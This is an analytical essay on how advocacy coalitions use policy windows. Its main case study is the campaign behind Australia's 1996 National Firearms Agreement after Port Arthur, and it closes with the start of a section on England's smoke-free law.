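He thinks the smaller professional community for hurricanes is one reason, but he lists several others. Earthquakes come without warning, which makes people dread them more. Large ones have struck California repeatedly, while large hurricanes are fewer and more scattered. Engineers can make buildings safer against earthquakes, whereas reducing hurricane damage depends on restricting where people build, which is generally unpopular. Because the two hazards differ in so many ways, the comparison can't show how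 much the experts contributed, though it fits the idea that a profession with its own programme gains more from each disaster.

### Why earlier shootings did not bring a national law

Australia had repeated shootings and, from 1987, organised campaigners. But at Prime Minister Bob Hawke's gun summit with the state premiers that December, two weeks after the second Melbourne shooting, governments could not even agree to ban military-style semi-automatics. Barrie Unsworth, the premier of New South Wales, walked out saying that it would "take a massacre in Tasmania" to get reform. John Cain, the premier of Victoria, said he hoped another disaster would not be necessary.

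The shootings changed some laws, but one state at a time. Victoria tightened its rules on semi-automatic long guns after its two shootings in 1987. After Strathfield, every jurisdiction except Tasmania and Queensland banned the sale of the kind of rifle later used at Port Arthur. Most governments could then say they had acted, but their residents could still buy one of these rifles in Tasmania or Queensland and take it home, where the police were unlikely to find out about it.

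Politicians also believed that gun control lost elections. Unsworth had introduced tougher laws, and his government lost heavily in 1988. The state Labor Party then treated the subject as untouchable. In 1994 Bob Carr, its next successful leader, cited that defeat as his reason for taking no initiative without consensus in parliament. One analyst calculated that gun control could have affected at most 5 of the 20 seats Labor lost. The party could have questioned this explanation for the defeat at any time, but it suited colleagues of Unsworth whose own decisions had also been unpopular.

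A change of leader interrupted the next attempt. In August 1991, when some commentators called gun control the hottest political issue in the country, Hawke promised in a television interview to press the states for action in November. He lost the prime ministership in December. His successor, Paul Keating, gradually made gun control part of a broader crime policy and by late 1995 had dropped it to prepare for an election.

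### Testing the explanations for 1996

Rebecca Peters has given several reasons why Port Arthur turned out differently. A reader can check each one by asking whether the same condition was present when an earlier attempt failed.

In March 1996, a forecaster could reasonably have expected John Howard, the newly elected conservative prime minister, to leave gun laws alone. Neither main party had promised uniform gun laws in the campaign, and his coalition depended partly on rural voters and gun owners. Howard had, however, said in a public speech in June 1995 that every effort should be made to limit the carrying of guns. A conservative leader was perhaps better placed than a Labor one to face down conservative opponents, but this would matter only if he decided to act.

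Everyone knew on the day of the massacre that the next federal election was a long way off, so Howard had time to recover from any backlash. But Hawke had won an election in July 1987, only five months before the failed summit, so a distant election was not enough by itself.

Most state governments belonged to Howard's side of politics, and Rebecca Peters thinks this gave him great powers of persuasion. Rob Borbidge, Queensland's premier since February 1996, supported the plan despite anger among his own voters. Party loyalty can't explain New South Wales's cooperation, because Carr led a Labor government that had opposed registration. From March 1995 to March 1996, Labor governed both the state and the country, and Carr's government still refused to cooperate. The state's earlier Liberal governments had also refused.

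The killings at Dunblane, in Scotland, had happened six weeks earlier, and Australian newspapers had printed many letters about them. A week after Dunblane, a man killed his former wife outside a family court in Sydney, and the *Sydney Morning Herald*'s letters editor wrote that grief had turned to anger at politicians. Campaigners could see all this in March, but the situation in 1987 had been similar. That August, ten days after the first Melbourne shooting, a gunman killed 16 people at Hungerford, in England. Britain banned most self-loading rifles as a result, but the Australian summit still failed.

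The dead and injured at Port Arthur came from every Australian state because the site attracted tourists. This explains the national agreement better than the other explanations do, because earlier shootings had mostly prompted changes in the state where they happened. Reporters could have found out within days where the victims lived. But the effect of the victims' origins is hard to separate from that of the death toll, which was far higher than before, and that of the location, since Tasmania was one of the two states that had blocked reform in 1987. Unsworth later said that Tasmania had not cared earlier because such things did not happen in its backyard. The location alone does not explain the agreement, because a gunman had killed six people in Queensland, the other state that blocked reform, in January 1996 without bringing a national agreement any closer.

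Only one of these attempts succeeded, and several conditions changed together, so we can't tell from the record which of them were necessary. It most likely succeeded because the whole country felt the harm and the prime minister was willing to confront the states. Hawke had said he could not change the constitution, but Howard let reluctant governments know that he would hold a referendum to take the power from them, and he was sure he would win it. No campaigner could have known on 28 April that he would go that far.

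A coalition watching for an opening should give more weight to a public commitment from a politician with the power to act, or to an old opponent changing position, than to another poll showing public support. About 90 per cent of people in Sydney and Melbourne already wanted a ban on semi-automatics in August 1991, much the same as in May 1996, so polls would have been a poor guide to when reform was possible. Howard's announcement on 29 April 1996 that he would pursue reforms, including a ban on self-loading weapons, was a better signal because he had the power to act and would have been embarrassed to back down.

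### Paying a group to wait

Kingdon wrote that people who miss a window "must bide their time until the next opportunity comes along" (quoted in Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*). Someone has to fund that wait, and a simple calculation shows how much time a group may need.

Suppose windows for a particular law arrive at random, on average once every five years. The chance of at least one window in *t* years is 1 − e^(−*rt*), where *r* is the average number of windows a year, here 0.2. That gives 45 per cent over 3 years (1 − e^(−0.6)) and 86 per cent over 10 years (1 − e^(−2)).

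On these assumptions, a window has a 45 per cent chance of opening during a three-year grant, so most such grants would end without one, however good the group was. If three years pass without a window, the chance for the next three years is still 45 per cent.

The length of funding can matter more than its size. Suppose a funder has $1.5 million and can pay for a larger group at $500,000 a year for 3 years or a smaller one at $150,000 a year for 10. Suppose also that windows open about once every five years, and that the larger group would turn 60 per cent of them into laws and the smaller one 40 per cent. The larger group would then have a 30 per cent chance of winning at least one law, and the smaller group a 55 per cent chance. The smaller group would remain the better choice as long as it could win more than 18 per cent of its windows. It might fall below that if it had too few people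 to handle a sudden rush of work, so a sensible funder would keep some money in reserve that it could release within days.

The formula assumes that the rate stays constant, that one window does not make another more or less likely, and that the group recognises every window and is ready for it. Real cases break these assumptions. Elections follow a timetable, so a group can plan to have more staff when one is due. Events can also cluster. Chapman's list of widely reported shootings has six in Australia in 1987. For the same average rate, clustering makes the gaps longer and lowers the chance of at least one window during a given grant.

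The rate is also very uncertain because it is based on so few events. If 1987, 1991 and 1996 count as national windows for gun control, there were three in about ten years, or 0.3 a year, and the usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.9 a year. At the bottom of that range, even a group with ten years of funding would have less than an even chance of seeing a window.

A funder assessing a group that is still waiting for an opening can ask to see its current draft and find out which officials have read it, but can't judge the group by the laws it has passed.

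## Acting while the opening lasts: Australia's twelve days in 1996

Australian radio and television stations broke the news from Port Arthur at about 3 pm on Sunday, 28 April 1996. At 4.39 pm Simon Chapman sent a press release to all the main news organisations, with his phone number and Rebecca Peters's at the bottom. Police had not yet caught the gunman, and nobody knew how many people he had killed. Chapman called on Prime Minister John Howard to act "tomorrow" and announce national gun registration, a ban on private ownership of semi-automatics, steep annual fees for licences and registration, and far tougher rules on who could own a gun. He accused state politicians of sending the problem to "backroom committees", and said over 90 per cent of the public would applaud Howard if he acted. Chapman reprints the release in *The massacre*, the chapter of his book about these days.

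### From the press release to the agreement

Howard said at a press conference the next morning that he would pursue reforms, including a ban on self-loading weapons. Within days he called an emergency meeting of the federal, state and territory police ministers for 10 May. He and his chief of staff, Grahame Morris, met Daryl Smeaton, the official who had served on the police ministers' working party. Smeaton and colleagues from the prime minister's office then spent a day and a half going through the options, according to Alpers and Ghazarian. But Queensland's police minister, Russell Cooper, said on television the night after the massacre that he opposed registration and did not want a "knee-jerk" reaction.

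On 30 April *The Australian* published an article by Peters about Tasmania's gun laws. A Tasmanian licence lasted for life and allowed its holder to buy any number of military-style semi-automatics, and no government department kept a record of the sales. Peters asked for registration of all guns, proof of a reason for owning one, and a ban on semi-automatics. Copies of the article circulated widely among journalists and political advisers, which Chapman puts down to its brief, plain account of the legal problem and the remedy.

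Much of the coalition's work in these days was answering the phone. Peters had two mobile phones, a pager and three phone lines, and most of the callers were journalists. In Hobart, Roland Browne took calls until midnight on the day of the massacre, and the BBC rang at six the next morning.

On 1 May Howard visited Port Arthur with Kim Beazley, the Labor leader of the opposition, and one other party leader. Alpers and Ghazarian write that Howard deliberately avoided mentioning parties so that partisan divisions would not defeat the proposal.

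New South Wales was more difficult. Its Labor premier, Bob Carr, had said he would not introduce registration unless the opposition parties supported it, and they had said they also wanted both sides to agree first. On 30 April Carr's own MPs rejected a motion to toughen the party's policy. On 2 May he announced that he would transfer the state's powers over guns to the federal government. Charles Watson, a professor who spoke for the coalition, called this a safe move for Carr, because it would work only if every state did the same and Queensland never would. Chapman suspected that Carr wanted to look tough and later blame the other states.

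The coalition had meanwhile sent every member of the state parliament a statement with four demands:

- the same gun laws in every state
- a proven reason before anyone could hold a gun licence
- registration of gun ownership, and of every sale or transfer
- an end to licences that lasted for life.

The campaigners planned to tell a rally in Sydney on Saturday, 4 May, where each party stood. By Friday morning the minor parties and several Labor members had replied, but the Liberal and National opposition had not. Four of the campaigners, including Chapman and Peters, asked to see Peter Collins, the Liberal leader. They went to the opposition first because a Liberal leader would want to appear consistent with Howard, and his signature would put pressure on Carr.

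Collins was surprised that the campaigners had not received his reply. He found the statement, already signed, and passed it to Ian Armstrong, the state leader of the rural National Party, who signed it without hesitation. Collins then attached a list of both parties' members of parliament and said he and Armstrong were signing for all of them. The campaigners left the building jubilant, but then one of them pointed out that they still needed Carr's signature. They went back, waited for over an hour, and got it, along with the police minister's. Peters held up the signed documents at the rally.

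Chapman reports a national phone poll about gun laws that AGB McNair conducted with 2,058 people between 3 and 5 May. Ninety per cent supported a ban on all automatic and semi-automatic guns, and 95 per cent supported a register of all guns. Support for the ban was 88 per cent in rural areas and 86 per cent in Queensland, the lowest figure for any state. If the sample was random, the national figures should be accurate to within about 1.5 percentage points. But the question about the ban combined semi-automatics with machine guns, which were already illegal for almost everyone, and neither question mentioned compensation or farmers' .22 rifles. That may be why Alpers and Ghazarian report much lower support for the agreement itself in many rural areas.

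On 6 May Howard told Parliament that he wanted to use "this very tragic moment" to bring about a profound cultural shift in attitudes to weapons (quoted by the National Museum of Australia). His cabinet discussed the plan just over a week after the massacre. Some ministers asked questions but none opposed it. Tim Fischer, the deputy prime minister and federal leader of the National Party, worried about his rural voters but promised to smooth over any problems with them.

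In *Now, about those guns*, an open letter in the *Sydney Morning Herald*, Chapman (1996) told the police ministers which excuses he expected to hear and answered each one. The reprint dates the letter 8 May, but his book gives 9 May, which fits better because he wrote that the ministers would meet "tomorrow". Also on 9 May, a pastor at the funeral of Nanette Mikac and her two small daughters, who had died at Port Arthur, asked the nation's leaders not to trade votes for lives. That night Chapman debated Ted Drane of the Sporting Shooters' Association of Australia on the television programme *Lateline*.

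The police ministers met for more than seven hours on 10 May and released their agreement at 6.20 pm. Howard said that evening that he doubted anyone would have thought it remotely achievable three weeks, or even a few days, earlier.

### What the governments agreed

The table compares the National Firearms Agreement with the coalition's short lists of demands: the one it drew up before the massacre and those in the press release, Peters's article and the statement of 3 May.

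| In the agreement | The coalition's position |
|---|---|
| The same minimum rules in every state and territory | A central demand for years |
| A ban on all self-loading rifles and on self-loading and pump-action shotguns, with exemptions mainly for farmers | On the earlier list, in the press release and in Peters's article |
| Registration of all guns, on linked police databases | On every list |
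| Proof of a "genuine reason" for owning a gun, which could not be self-defence | Proof of reason was on the earlier list, in Peters's article and in the statement, but none of them mentioned self-defence |
| Licences lasting no more than five years | "No lifetime licences" in the statement |
| A minimum age of 18, and no licence for anyone with a conviction for violence or a domestic violence order in the past five years | The press release asked for tougher rules on ownership without giving details |
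| A 28-day wait, safety training, secure storage, and sales only through licensed dealers | Not on the short lists, but recommended by the National Committee on Violence in 1990 |
| A separate permit for each gun, and limits on buying ammunition | Not on the short lists |
| A compulsory buyback of banned guns at market value, paid for by raising an income tax levy | Not on the short lists. Chapman's letter supported a buyback but wanted gun owners to pay for it |

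The ministers accepted all of the coalition's main public demands except the steep annual fees. Chapman later wrote for The Conversation that advocates had sought nearly all of the reforms for years. This is fair if "advocates" includes earlier groups and official reviews. The coalition's own short lists covered fewer than half of the ten items in his summary of the agreement, although it may have asked for others in longer submissions.

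Chapman's proposals differed most from the governments' plan over money. He proposed charging anyone who kept a legal gun perhaps $300 to register it, which he said would more than cover the cost of buying back the banned ones. He admitted that the fee might lead many shooters to avoid registering, so he also suggested a higher sales tax on guns and ammunition. The governments charged taxpayers instead, which removed one reason for owners to hide their guns. Chapman also wanted the buyback to cover guns that were still legal, so that people with a single shotgun would have a reason to hand it in, but the ministers limited it to banned weapons.

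### What the campaigners had to decide

The coalition spoke on the first afternoon, before the police had released the names of the dead. On Monday morning, while the gunman was still holding off police at a guesthouse, a Tasmanian gun lobbyist defended the free sale of military weapons on national radio. If the coalition had waited a few days out of respect, Howard would have held his first press conference without hearing from it, and reporters would have had only the gun lobby to quote.

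Speaking so early was risky because on Sunday afternoon the campaigners could not have known much about which guns the killer had used or how he had got them. If he had used a legally registered pistol, as the Dunblane killer had six weeks earlier, a call for a ban on semi-automatics and a register would have seemed unrelated to the crime. The coalition was partly lucky that the facts fitted its demands so well. A group in the same position could reduce the risk by calling for action at once but holding back claims about the case until the police confirm them.

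Campaigners accused of exploiting a tragedy can also invite people who have suffered from similar crimes to speak. Virginia Handmer, whose 15-year-old daughter had died in a shooting in 1993, addressed the Sydney rally. In his chapter, Chapman advises groups to keep contact details for such people and note who is willing to talk to the media. He warns against assuming they will all support gun control, since some want harsher punishment instead and the gun lobby may recruit them.

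The usual next step would have been another inquiry. Chapman describes how politicians express shock and then refer the problem to experts, and by the time the experts report, the public has calmed down and opponents have had months to lobby. Smeaton told Alpers and Ghazarian that the Howard government's strategy was to present Port Arthur as the "last straw", so that nobody could treat it as the start of another round of discussions.

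But inquiries don't always stop a reform. After Dunblane, the British government set up a public inquiry under a judge, Lord Cullen, which reported in October 1996. The government then banned most handguns, and its successor banned the rest in 1997. Australian ministers already had the findings of earlier inquiries. A group whose problem nobody had studied would have a weaker case for opposing an inquiry, and might do better to ask for a short deadline.

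The campaigners also had to decide whether to accept less than their full list of demands. They called the four points of 3 May a minimum, and the ban on semi-automatics was not among them. Howard had already announced that he wanted the ban, and the coalition kept arguing for it in the media. The coalition could therefore ask state politicians to sign a short list without giving up its other demands.

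On the eve of the meeting, Victoria's police minister reportedly wanted to exempt .22 rifles and pump-action shotguns from the ban on the grounds that they were ineffective beyond 40 metres. The advocates refused to bargain. Chapman called the proposal an obscenity and pointed out that the gunman had shot the victims in the Port Arthur café at close range. Handmer's daughter had died from a .22 bullet fired from 106 metres away.

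The short statement was ambiguous. In June, Armstrong claimed that by agreeing to registration of "ownership" he had meant only a record of who owned guns, not how many or what type. Chapman concedes that "registration of every gun" would have been clearer. The coalition could have had a lawyer test the phrase in the months before the massacre.

The campaigners chose to debate the gun lobby's leaders, even though this gave the lobby some publicity, and adjusted their answers as its case changed. Soon after the massacre, most of those leaders stopped defending military-style rifles and concentrated on keeping .22s legal, so the campaigners began collecting cases of people killed with .22s. Some gun advocates harmed their own side more than any reply could. On 9 May, Ian McNiven of the Firearms Owners' Association told a national television audience that military-style semi-automatics were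 essential to the country's defence. Chapman recalls in The Conversation that journalists often asked the coalition whom to interview on the other side, and that it had plenty of extremists to choose from. This was effective, but it made viewers less likely to hear the better objections.

### The arguments and the best replies

The case for the ban was that semi-automatics let one person kill many people before anyone can stop him. At Port Arthur the gunman fired 29 shots in about 90 seconds and killed 20 people in the café. Federal government figures published that November covered 14 massacres in Australia and New Zealand over the previous decade. The six killers who had used military-style semi-automatics accounted for 74 per cent of the deaths. The figures can't show how much of this higher toll was due to the guns, since a man who intends to kill many strangers may also choose a more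 powerful weapon. But they made it hard to defend selling such rifles to the public.

The dispute over the .22 was closer. Drane called these rifles "innocent" because no mass killer had used one. He was wrong, and on *Lateline* Chapman listed mass killings in which they had been used. A semi-automatic .22 had been the main weapon in four such shootings in Australia and New Zealand, which killed 27 people. Newspapers also reported that .22s accounted for 40 per cent of Australian gun homicides in 1992–93, compared with 7 per cent for high-powered semi-automatics like those used at Port Arthur. But the 40 per cent included single-shot .22s, which remained legal, so it was weak evidence for banning only the semi-automatic ones. An opponent could also have used the 7 per cent to argue that the ban would do little about ordinary gun murders.

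The campaigners' best argument for registration was that Australians already registered cars, boats and even dogs. They added that every state had registered handguns for decades. Opponents replied that criminals would not register their guns and that many other owners would not bother. Chapman accepts the second claim, since many shooters had ignored registration in the states that already required it. He answered that the police had rarely enforced it, and that nobody would abolish car registration because some drivers evade it.

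His more practical argument was that licensing gun owners does little without a register of their guns. John McGowan, who shot the two police officers at Crescent Head in 1995, had let his shooter's licence expire some years earlier. Because the state kept no register of rifles, nothing prompted the police to check whether he still had a gun, and the officers who came to his house had no warning that he did.

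The gun lobby's main alternative was a register of prohibited people, such as violent criminals and those with serious mental illness. Philip Alpers, a researcher from New Zealand, had counted 70 deaths in 11 multiple shootings between 1987 and 1993. Licensed gun owners had killed 50 of the victims, and people with no history of violent crime or mental illness had killed 60. The register would have missed most of these killers. Chapman made the same point in his open letter, but the letter, at least as reprinted, gives 71 victims out of 92 as 88 per cent, when it is 77 per cent. The mistake doesn't affect the argument, but an opponent who noticed it could have used it to discredit the rest.

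The Port Arthur killer's case gave opponents a stronger argument, that the authorities should first enforce existing laws. He had no gun licence, although Tasmania required one. He told police that a Hobart dealer had sold him a semi-automatic rifle for $5,000 without asking to see a licence. Two days before the massacre, a dealer had refused to return another rifle he had brought in for repair unless he showed a licence. The rule could therefore work when dealers followed it. The campaigners could reply that Tasmania made the rule easy to break, because dealers did not have to report who bought a rifle.

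Drane's best objection was about fairness. He told a television interviewer on 9 May that he had owned his .22 for 36 years and that the government proposed to jail him if he kept it. He had harmed nobody, and no statistic about other gun owners could change that. The coalition answered that everyone puts up with airport searches and random breath tests without feeling accused of a crime. The comparison was weak because an airport search doesn't permanently take away a passenger's property. The government gave a better answer by offering to pay market value for the guns.

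Campaigners and ministers warned against going "down the American path", a phrase that gun control groups had used for years. It was easy to repeat and put the gun lobby on the defensive. On the day of the meeting, a Sporting Shooters' Association official replied that some American states, such as North Dakota and Nebraska, had very low murder rates. The comparison is a fair warning against treating gun numbers as the only cause of violence, but two thinly populated states could not reassure Australians who had just seen a massacre in Tasmania, another place they had thought of as quiet.

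### How much the coalition caused

Most of the detailed evidence comes from people who wanted the reform. Chapman and Peters took part in the campaign, and Alpers gave the coalition data and commented on drafts of Chapman's book. Howard and Smeaton had their own reputations to consider when they spoke to Alpers and Ghazarian in 2018, 22 years after the events. The National Museum's short account credits Howard's leadership and calls the support of Fischer and Beazley crucial, but does not name the coalition.

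Chapman claims less credit for the lobby groups than his role might suggest. He writes that ordinary citizens and politicians "greatly overshadowed" them in the public debate, and that it is impossible to overstate what Howard and his attorney general, Daryl Williams, contributed. Alpers sympathizes with the campaign but gives much of the credit for the text to an official. Both men are more believable on these points because they had reason to say the opposite.

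Howard himself made the decision to act. He had spoken in favour of controlling guns in June 1995 and again in a televised election debate with Paul Keating, so the coalition did not have to persuade him in April. He told Alpers and Ghazarian that it took "all of five minutes" to see how to respond, and that his huge majority made him feel he had to use his authority. The press release came before his announcement, but there is no evidence that he read it or needed to. The coalition may have helped indirectly, since its years of publicity had made a ban and a register familiar, but Howard could also have learned of both from official reports.

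Accounts differ on where the text came from. Alpers and Ghazarian trace it to the police ministers' working party and say Howard's office sidelined Williams, whereas Chapman credits Williams, federal officials and the 1990 report. Chapman also says the resolutions the police ministers had drafted by late 1995 were barely stronger than the weakest state laws, because the ministers had consulted the gun lobby but no public health groups.

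If those resolutions were the document Smeaton used, he and his colleagues must have strengthened them a great deal after the massacre, and the existing draft would explain the reform's speed better than its strength. The working party may equally have had a stronger paper that ministers had not adopted. Either way, officials wrote the final text. Its ban on semi-automatics was closer to the coalition's demands than to the 1990 report, but Howard had committed to the ban within a day.

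Persuading the states was harder, and it is where the coalition has its strongest claim to have made a difference. Carr had said he would accept registration only if the opposition agreed. Three days after his party had refused to change its position, the campaigners secured the opposition's agreement in one afternoon. Chapman says the New South Wales government openly supported gun control from then on, and the coalition believes it played an important part in the change.

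Other pressures pushed Carr in the same direction. Howard's plan was public, newspapers were attacking politicians who hesitated, and nine in ten people wanted the ban. Tasmania's Liberal premier, Tony Rundle, reversed his government's position in the same fortnight, and Chapman mentions no similar pledge by the parties there. Howard's threat to take the power from the states by referendum may have mattered too, but the sources differ on when he made it. Alpers and Ghazarian place it before the agreement, while Chapman describes it as a response to states that wavered afterwards. If Chapman is right, the threat can't explain why the states agreed on 10 May.

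New South Wales would probably have agreed without the coalition's visit, but perhaps later and with more conditions. The signatures committed both sides of its parliament to registration a week before the ministers met, so Carr could no longer use the opposition as a reason to refuse.

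## From lobbying the government to helping it explain the law

After the agreement of 10 May 1996, six states and two territories still needed to pass their own acts before anyone had to register a rifle or hand in a semi-automatic. That evening Rebecca Peters said the next job was to keep up the pressure on state governments so that the gun lobby could not talk them out of it.

The Australian coalition only partly moved from lobbying to explaining the law. It defended Howard's plan in public but kept lobbying the states until they had legislated, and its work with the federal government seems to have been slight and informal.

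### What changes once a government commits itself

Before a government commits itself, a coalition mainly needs to reach the few people who can put a proposal before a cabinet or parliament. Afterwards, it also has to reach legislators who took no part in the decision but must vote on it, and the people who must obey the new rules. Their questions are practical. An Australian farmer in June 1996 would have wanted to know whether he could keep his semi-automatic .22 and, if not, how much he would get for it and when he had to hand it in.

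The coalition has to make its message more exact and be careful about what it promises. At a pro-gun rally in Sydney on 15 June 1996, Mike Ascher of the New South Wales Amateur Pistol Association mocked the idea that getting rid of guns would stop murders and robberies. Chapman answers that no country has a gun death rate of zero, and that nobody would condemn random breath tests for only halving drunk driving. A campaign that had promised an end to gun violence could not have given that answer.

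Relations with ministers change too. A minister who has announced a law needs it to succeed, and criticism from the experts who asked for it can damage the law as well as the minister. Only the government can announce prices, dates and penalties, but a surgeon or a bereaved parent can speak to people who distrust politicians.

Opponents who have lost the main argument turn to exemptions, definitions and costs, or argue that the law will fail before there are any results. In December 1996 the Sporting Shooters' Association put a pamphlet in letterboxes across Australia that turned the campaigners' slogan against them. It claimed that Howard's laws were taking the country down the American path, because more than 20,000 gun laws in the United States had failed to reduce crime. Chapman thinks the American laws failed mainly because they differ between states and even between local areas. His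 explanation leaves out how many guns Americans already owned.

Chapman also describes how the coalition, which had been almost the only regular public voice for reform, now had to keep the public angry and challenge any sign of inadequate laws. This work had more to do with protecting an agreement than explaining it.

### Pressure on the states, May to July 1996

The National Party, which represented rural voters in Howard's government, was under the most strain. The Shooters Party, a small party opposed to the new laws, handed out leaflets and held meetings in National seats, and the whole executive of at least one National branch reportedly resigned to join it. Tim Fischer, the National Party's federal leader, told Alpers and Ghazarian that protesters hanged him in effigy and that National MPs berated the party's leaders in private. He said he had to go out in public and "explain, and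 explain, and explain".

Some rural politicians protested in ways that could not stop the laws. On 19 June two Labor members walked out of a party meeting in New South Wales, saying they had not had time to consult their voters. Twelve National members of the state parliament backed an amendment against registration, though it had no chance of passing. These protests may have made the laws easier to pass, because the members could show their voters that they had resisted.

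Howard tried to explain the laws in person. In mid-June he spoke to about 3,000 people at a pro-gun rally in Sale, a country town in Victoria. He wore a bullet-proof vest on security advice, and its outline showed through his suit in the photographs. The crowd called him a Nazi. The next day he told Parliament that a leader had a duty to explain such decisions "in direct and simple terms" and that he would make more such visits, but he made none. Chapman suggests that Howard's advisers may have thought them unnecessary, given how much support he had.

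A poll taken the same weekend put Howard's personal approval in country areas at 66 per cent, six points higher than in May and slightly above his rating in the cities. The visit can't explain much of that rise, since many respondents would have answered before they heard about it. But the figure suggests the rally crowds were a poor guide to rural opinion as a whole.

Howard's government also admitted that the law would be hard on gun owners. Alpers and Ghazarian report that he told his own MPs a week after the massacre that the plan was a "very tough proposal", and that the government tried to reassure law-abiding owners that nobody regarded them as criminals. This was probably more persuasive to farmers than anything the expert coalition could have told them, because it came from a politician they might have voted for.

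The most serious attempt to change the agreement concerned "crimping", which meant altering a semi-automatic or pump-action gun so that it fired no more than two shots before reloading. Queensland, Western Australia and the Northern Territory wanted to let owners do this instead of surrendering their guns, and Fischer argued for it in the federal cabinet. Supporters claimed it would save $100 million in compensation, although Chapman says nobody explained where the figure came from.

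Their better argument was that more owners would comply. One backbencher said it was better for 90 per cent of owners to modify their guns than for 50 per cent to hand them in. The proposal depended on whether owners could undo the crimping. A ballistics expert advised the government that most would find this difficult if a gunsmith had done the work. The Defence Department then reported that crimping could be undone within an hour, and Howard, who had opposed it from the start, ruled it out.

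The coalition also campaigned against crimping. Its members distrusted the idea because the gun lobby supported it, and Ted Drane of the Sporting Shooters' Association helped their case by admitting that owners could reverse the crimping. On 17 July, the morning of a second police ministers' meeting, the *Sydney Morning Herald* published an article in which Peters pointed out that crimping would save the states nothing, because the federal government was paying the compensation.

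In Hobart, the Tasmanian coalition called for a national referendum if any state broke its promise. Walter Mikac, whose wife and two daughters had died at Port Arthur, spoke at its press conference and said that anything less than the full agreement would betray the 35 victims. He later laid roses on the steps of the Tasmanian parliament while some members inside argued for loopholes. Chapman observes that the gun lobby never replied directly to people like Mikac. Statements like his made weakening the law look shameful, but they could not settle technical questions such as whether crimping was reversible.

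Howard gave the states until 22 July to drop crimping and threatened to hold the referendum himself if they refused. The chief minister of the Northern Territory conceded that it would be "reckless and irresponsible" to force a $50 million vote that Howard would easily win. All the governments gave way before the deadline. The threat and the Defence Department's finding are enough to explain why they did, even without the coalition, although Peters's article and the press conference in Hobart made it harder for a state to present crimping as a harmless detail.

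The states and territories passed their laws over the following weeks and months, with the Northern Territory last. Chapman writes that most of the agreement became law as planned, though several states toned down parts of it.

### What the coalition did for the federal government

Officials from the Commonwealth Law Enforcement Board, a federal body, helped to draft the legislation and briefed politicians. The coalition had no such role. It became a national organisation on 15 June, with Peters as its coordinator, and had a secretary in its Sydney office from May to December. Dozens of volunteers did the rest of the work, and Peters often worked 16 hours a day, seven days a week.

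The coalition helped the government mainly by arguing for the plan in the media, where many others also defended it. John Laws, a radio host with more than 2.5 million listeners a day, supported the ban throughout and apparently received threats from shooters. Members of the public answered the gun lobby so readily, in letters and calls to radio stations, that the coalition often did not need to.

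The coalition also asked for more than the government was offering, which it could not have done if it had agreed to repeat only the government's message. In the 17 July article, Peters repeated Chapman's call to extend the buyback to guns that were still legal, because many owners of single-shot rifles would fail the new requirement to have a good reason for owning one. Chapman writes that the demand was serious but could also have worked as an ambit claim, an Australian term for an opening bid that nobody expects to win in full. Politicians could tell shooters they had refused it, and the existing buyback would look moderate by comparison.

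In September the coalition sided with the federal government in a dispute over funding for the buyback. New South Wales and Queensland complained that they were not getting enough money to run it, and New South Wales had not begun its buyback even though it had passed its law months earlier. The coalition argued that Victoria, South Australia and Western Australia had paid for their own gun registers before the massacre, and that Victoria and South Australia had started their buybacks on time.

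This was a fair point about delay, but doctors and lawyers had no special knowledge of how much police administration should cost. The federal government later agreed to pay for the whole buyback, conceding a claim the coalition had publicly dismissed. A group that defends an ally on matters outside its expertise can end up defending a position the ally later gives up.

### Explaining the buyback

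Australia's buyback was compulsory, so owners needed to know how much the government would pay them. Before the government announced any details, one gun owner claimed he would get $200 for a shotgun worth more than $600. Drane said on television that the owner of a $2,000 gun might be offered $100. He also put the total cost at $1 billion, twice his earlier estimate. John Tingle, the Shooters Party's member of the New South Wales parliament, said some semi-automatics were worth as much as $70,000.

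On 30 July newspapers printed long lists of what the government would pay. It had based the prices, which ranged from $60 to $10,000, on dealers' catalogues from March 1996, before the massacre. Owners would pay no tax on the money. Anyone with an expensive gun that was not a military type could ask an approved dealer to try to sell it overseas for more. The coalition could have denied the rumours, but disproving them required a list that only the government could publish.

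Victoria was the first state to start buying guns, and it paid owners on the spot. From mid-August, television viewers saw men queuing for their money and machines crushing the guns. This footage probably did more than a leaflet to convince other owners that the scheme was real. Queensland began last, in January 1997, so for several months where owners should take their guns depended on where they lived.

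Gun dealers then claimed that owners were spending their compensation on new guns, which would have made the buyback look pointless. But Robert Brewer, secretary of the Victorian dealers' association, said owners were buying only eight replacements for every 100 guns they handed in. He had no reason to exaggerate the scheme's success, because so few replacements would mean less business for his members.

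By October 1997 the states had collected 640,401 guns and paid their owners about $304 million, or $475 a gun. Alpers and Ghazarian give a final count of 659,940 guns and a cost of $500 million, which presumably includes the cost of running the scheme. The extra income tax cost the average taxpayer $15.

These large totals don't show how many owners obeyed. Before the buyback, federal officials estimated that Australians owned about 1,488,000 of the guns to be banned. If they were right, owners handed in 43 per cent of them, less than even the 50 per cent the backbencher had predicted. Nobody had counted the guns in the states without registers, so the estimate could be far off. Still, it gives the argument for crimping more weight than the campaigners gave it at the time, although crimping would have been a weak control because an owner could undo it in an hour.

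The public as a whole remained pleased with the government's handling of gun control. In a national poll on the first anniversary of Howard's election, 63 per cent rated it good or very good, the highest figure for any of 19 issues and well above the average of 27.5 per cent.

### England's smoke-free law

Action on Smoking and Health (ASH), a British charity, spent years trying to end smoking in workplaces before it succeeded. *Comprehensive smoke‐free legislation in England* (Arnott, Dockrell and colleagues, 2007) describes the campaign using a diary that its authors kept from 2003. The account comes from the winning side, since Deborah Arnott was ASH's chief executive for many years and another of the four authors had been its public affairs manager.

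The Labour government elected in 1997 preferred to leave smoking restrictions to voluntary action. Health groups tried to persuade it to adopt a workplace safety code that would have exempted pubs and restaurants, but by 2003 they had failed. They then asked for a law covering every workplace, even though the health minister did not support one. The British Heart Foundation and Cancer Research UK, two much larger charities, paid for ASH's lobbying and joined its Smokefree Action Coalition.

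The pressure for this law came partly from places that already had smoke-free laws or wanted them, rather than from a disaster. According to the Local Government Association's *Smoke free 10 years on*, Ireland became the first country with a smoke-free law in 2004, Liverpool's city council then sought an act of Parliament for its own ban, and other councils looked to do the same. Scotland's ban followed in 2006.

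A patchwork of local bans would have been awkward for pub companies, and the campaigners used this. Arnott and colleagues point out that the hospitality trade and the tobacco industry had different interests. Tobacco companies lose sales wherever people smoke less, while a pub loses customers mainly if the pub down the road still allows smoking. A national law with no exemptions therefore treats pubs more fairly than a partial one, and it also protects owners from lawsuits by staff whose health has suffered.

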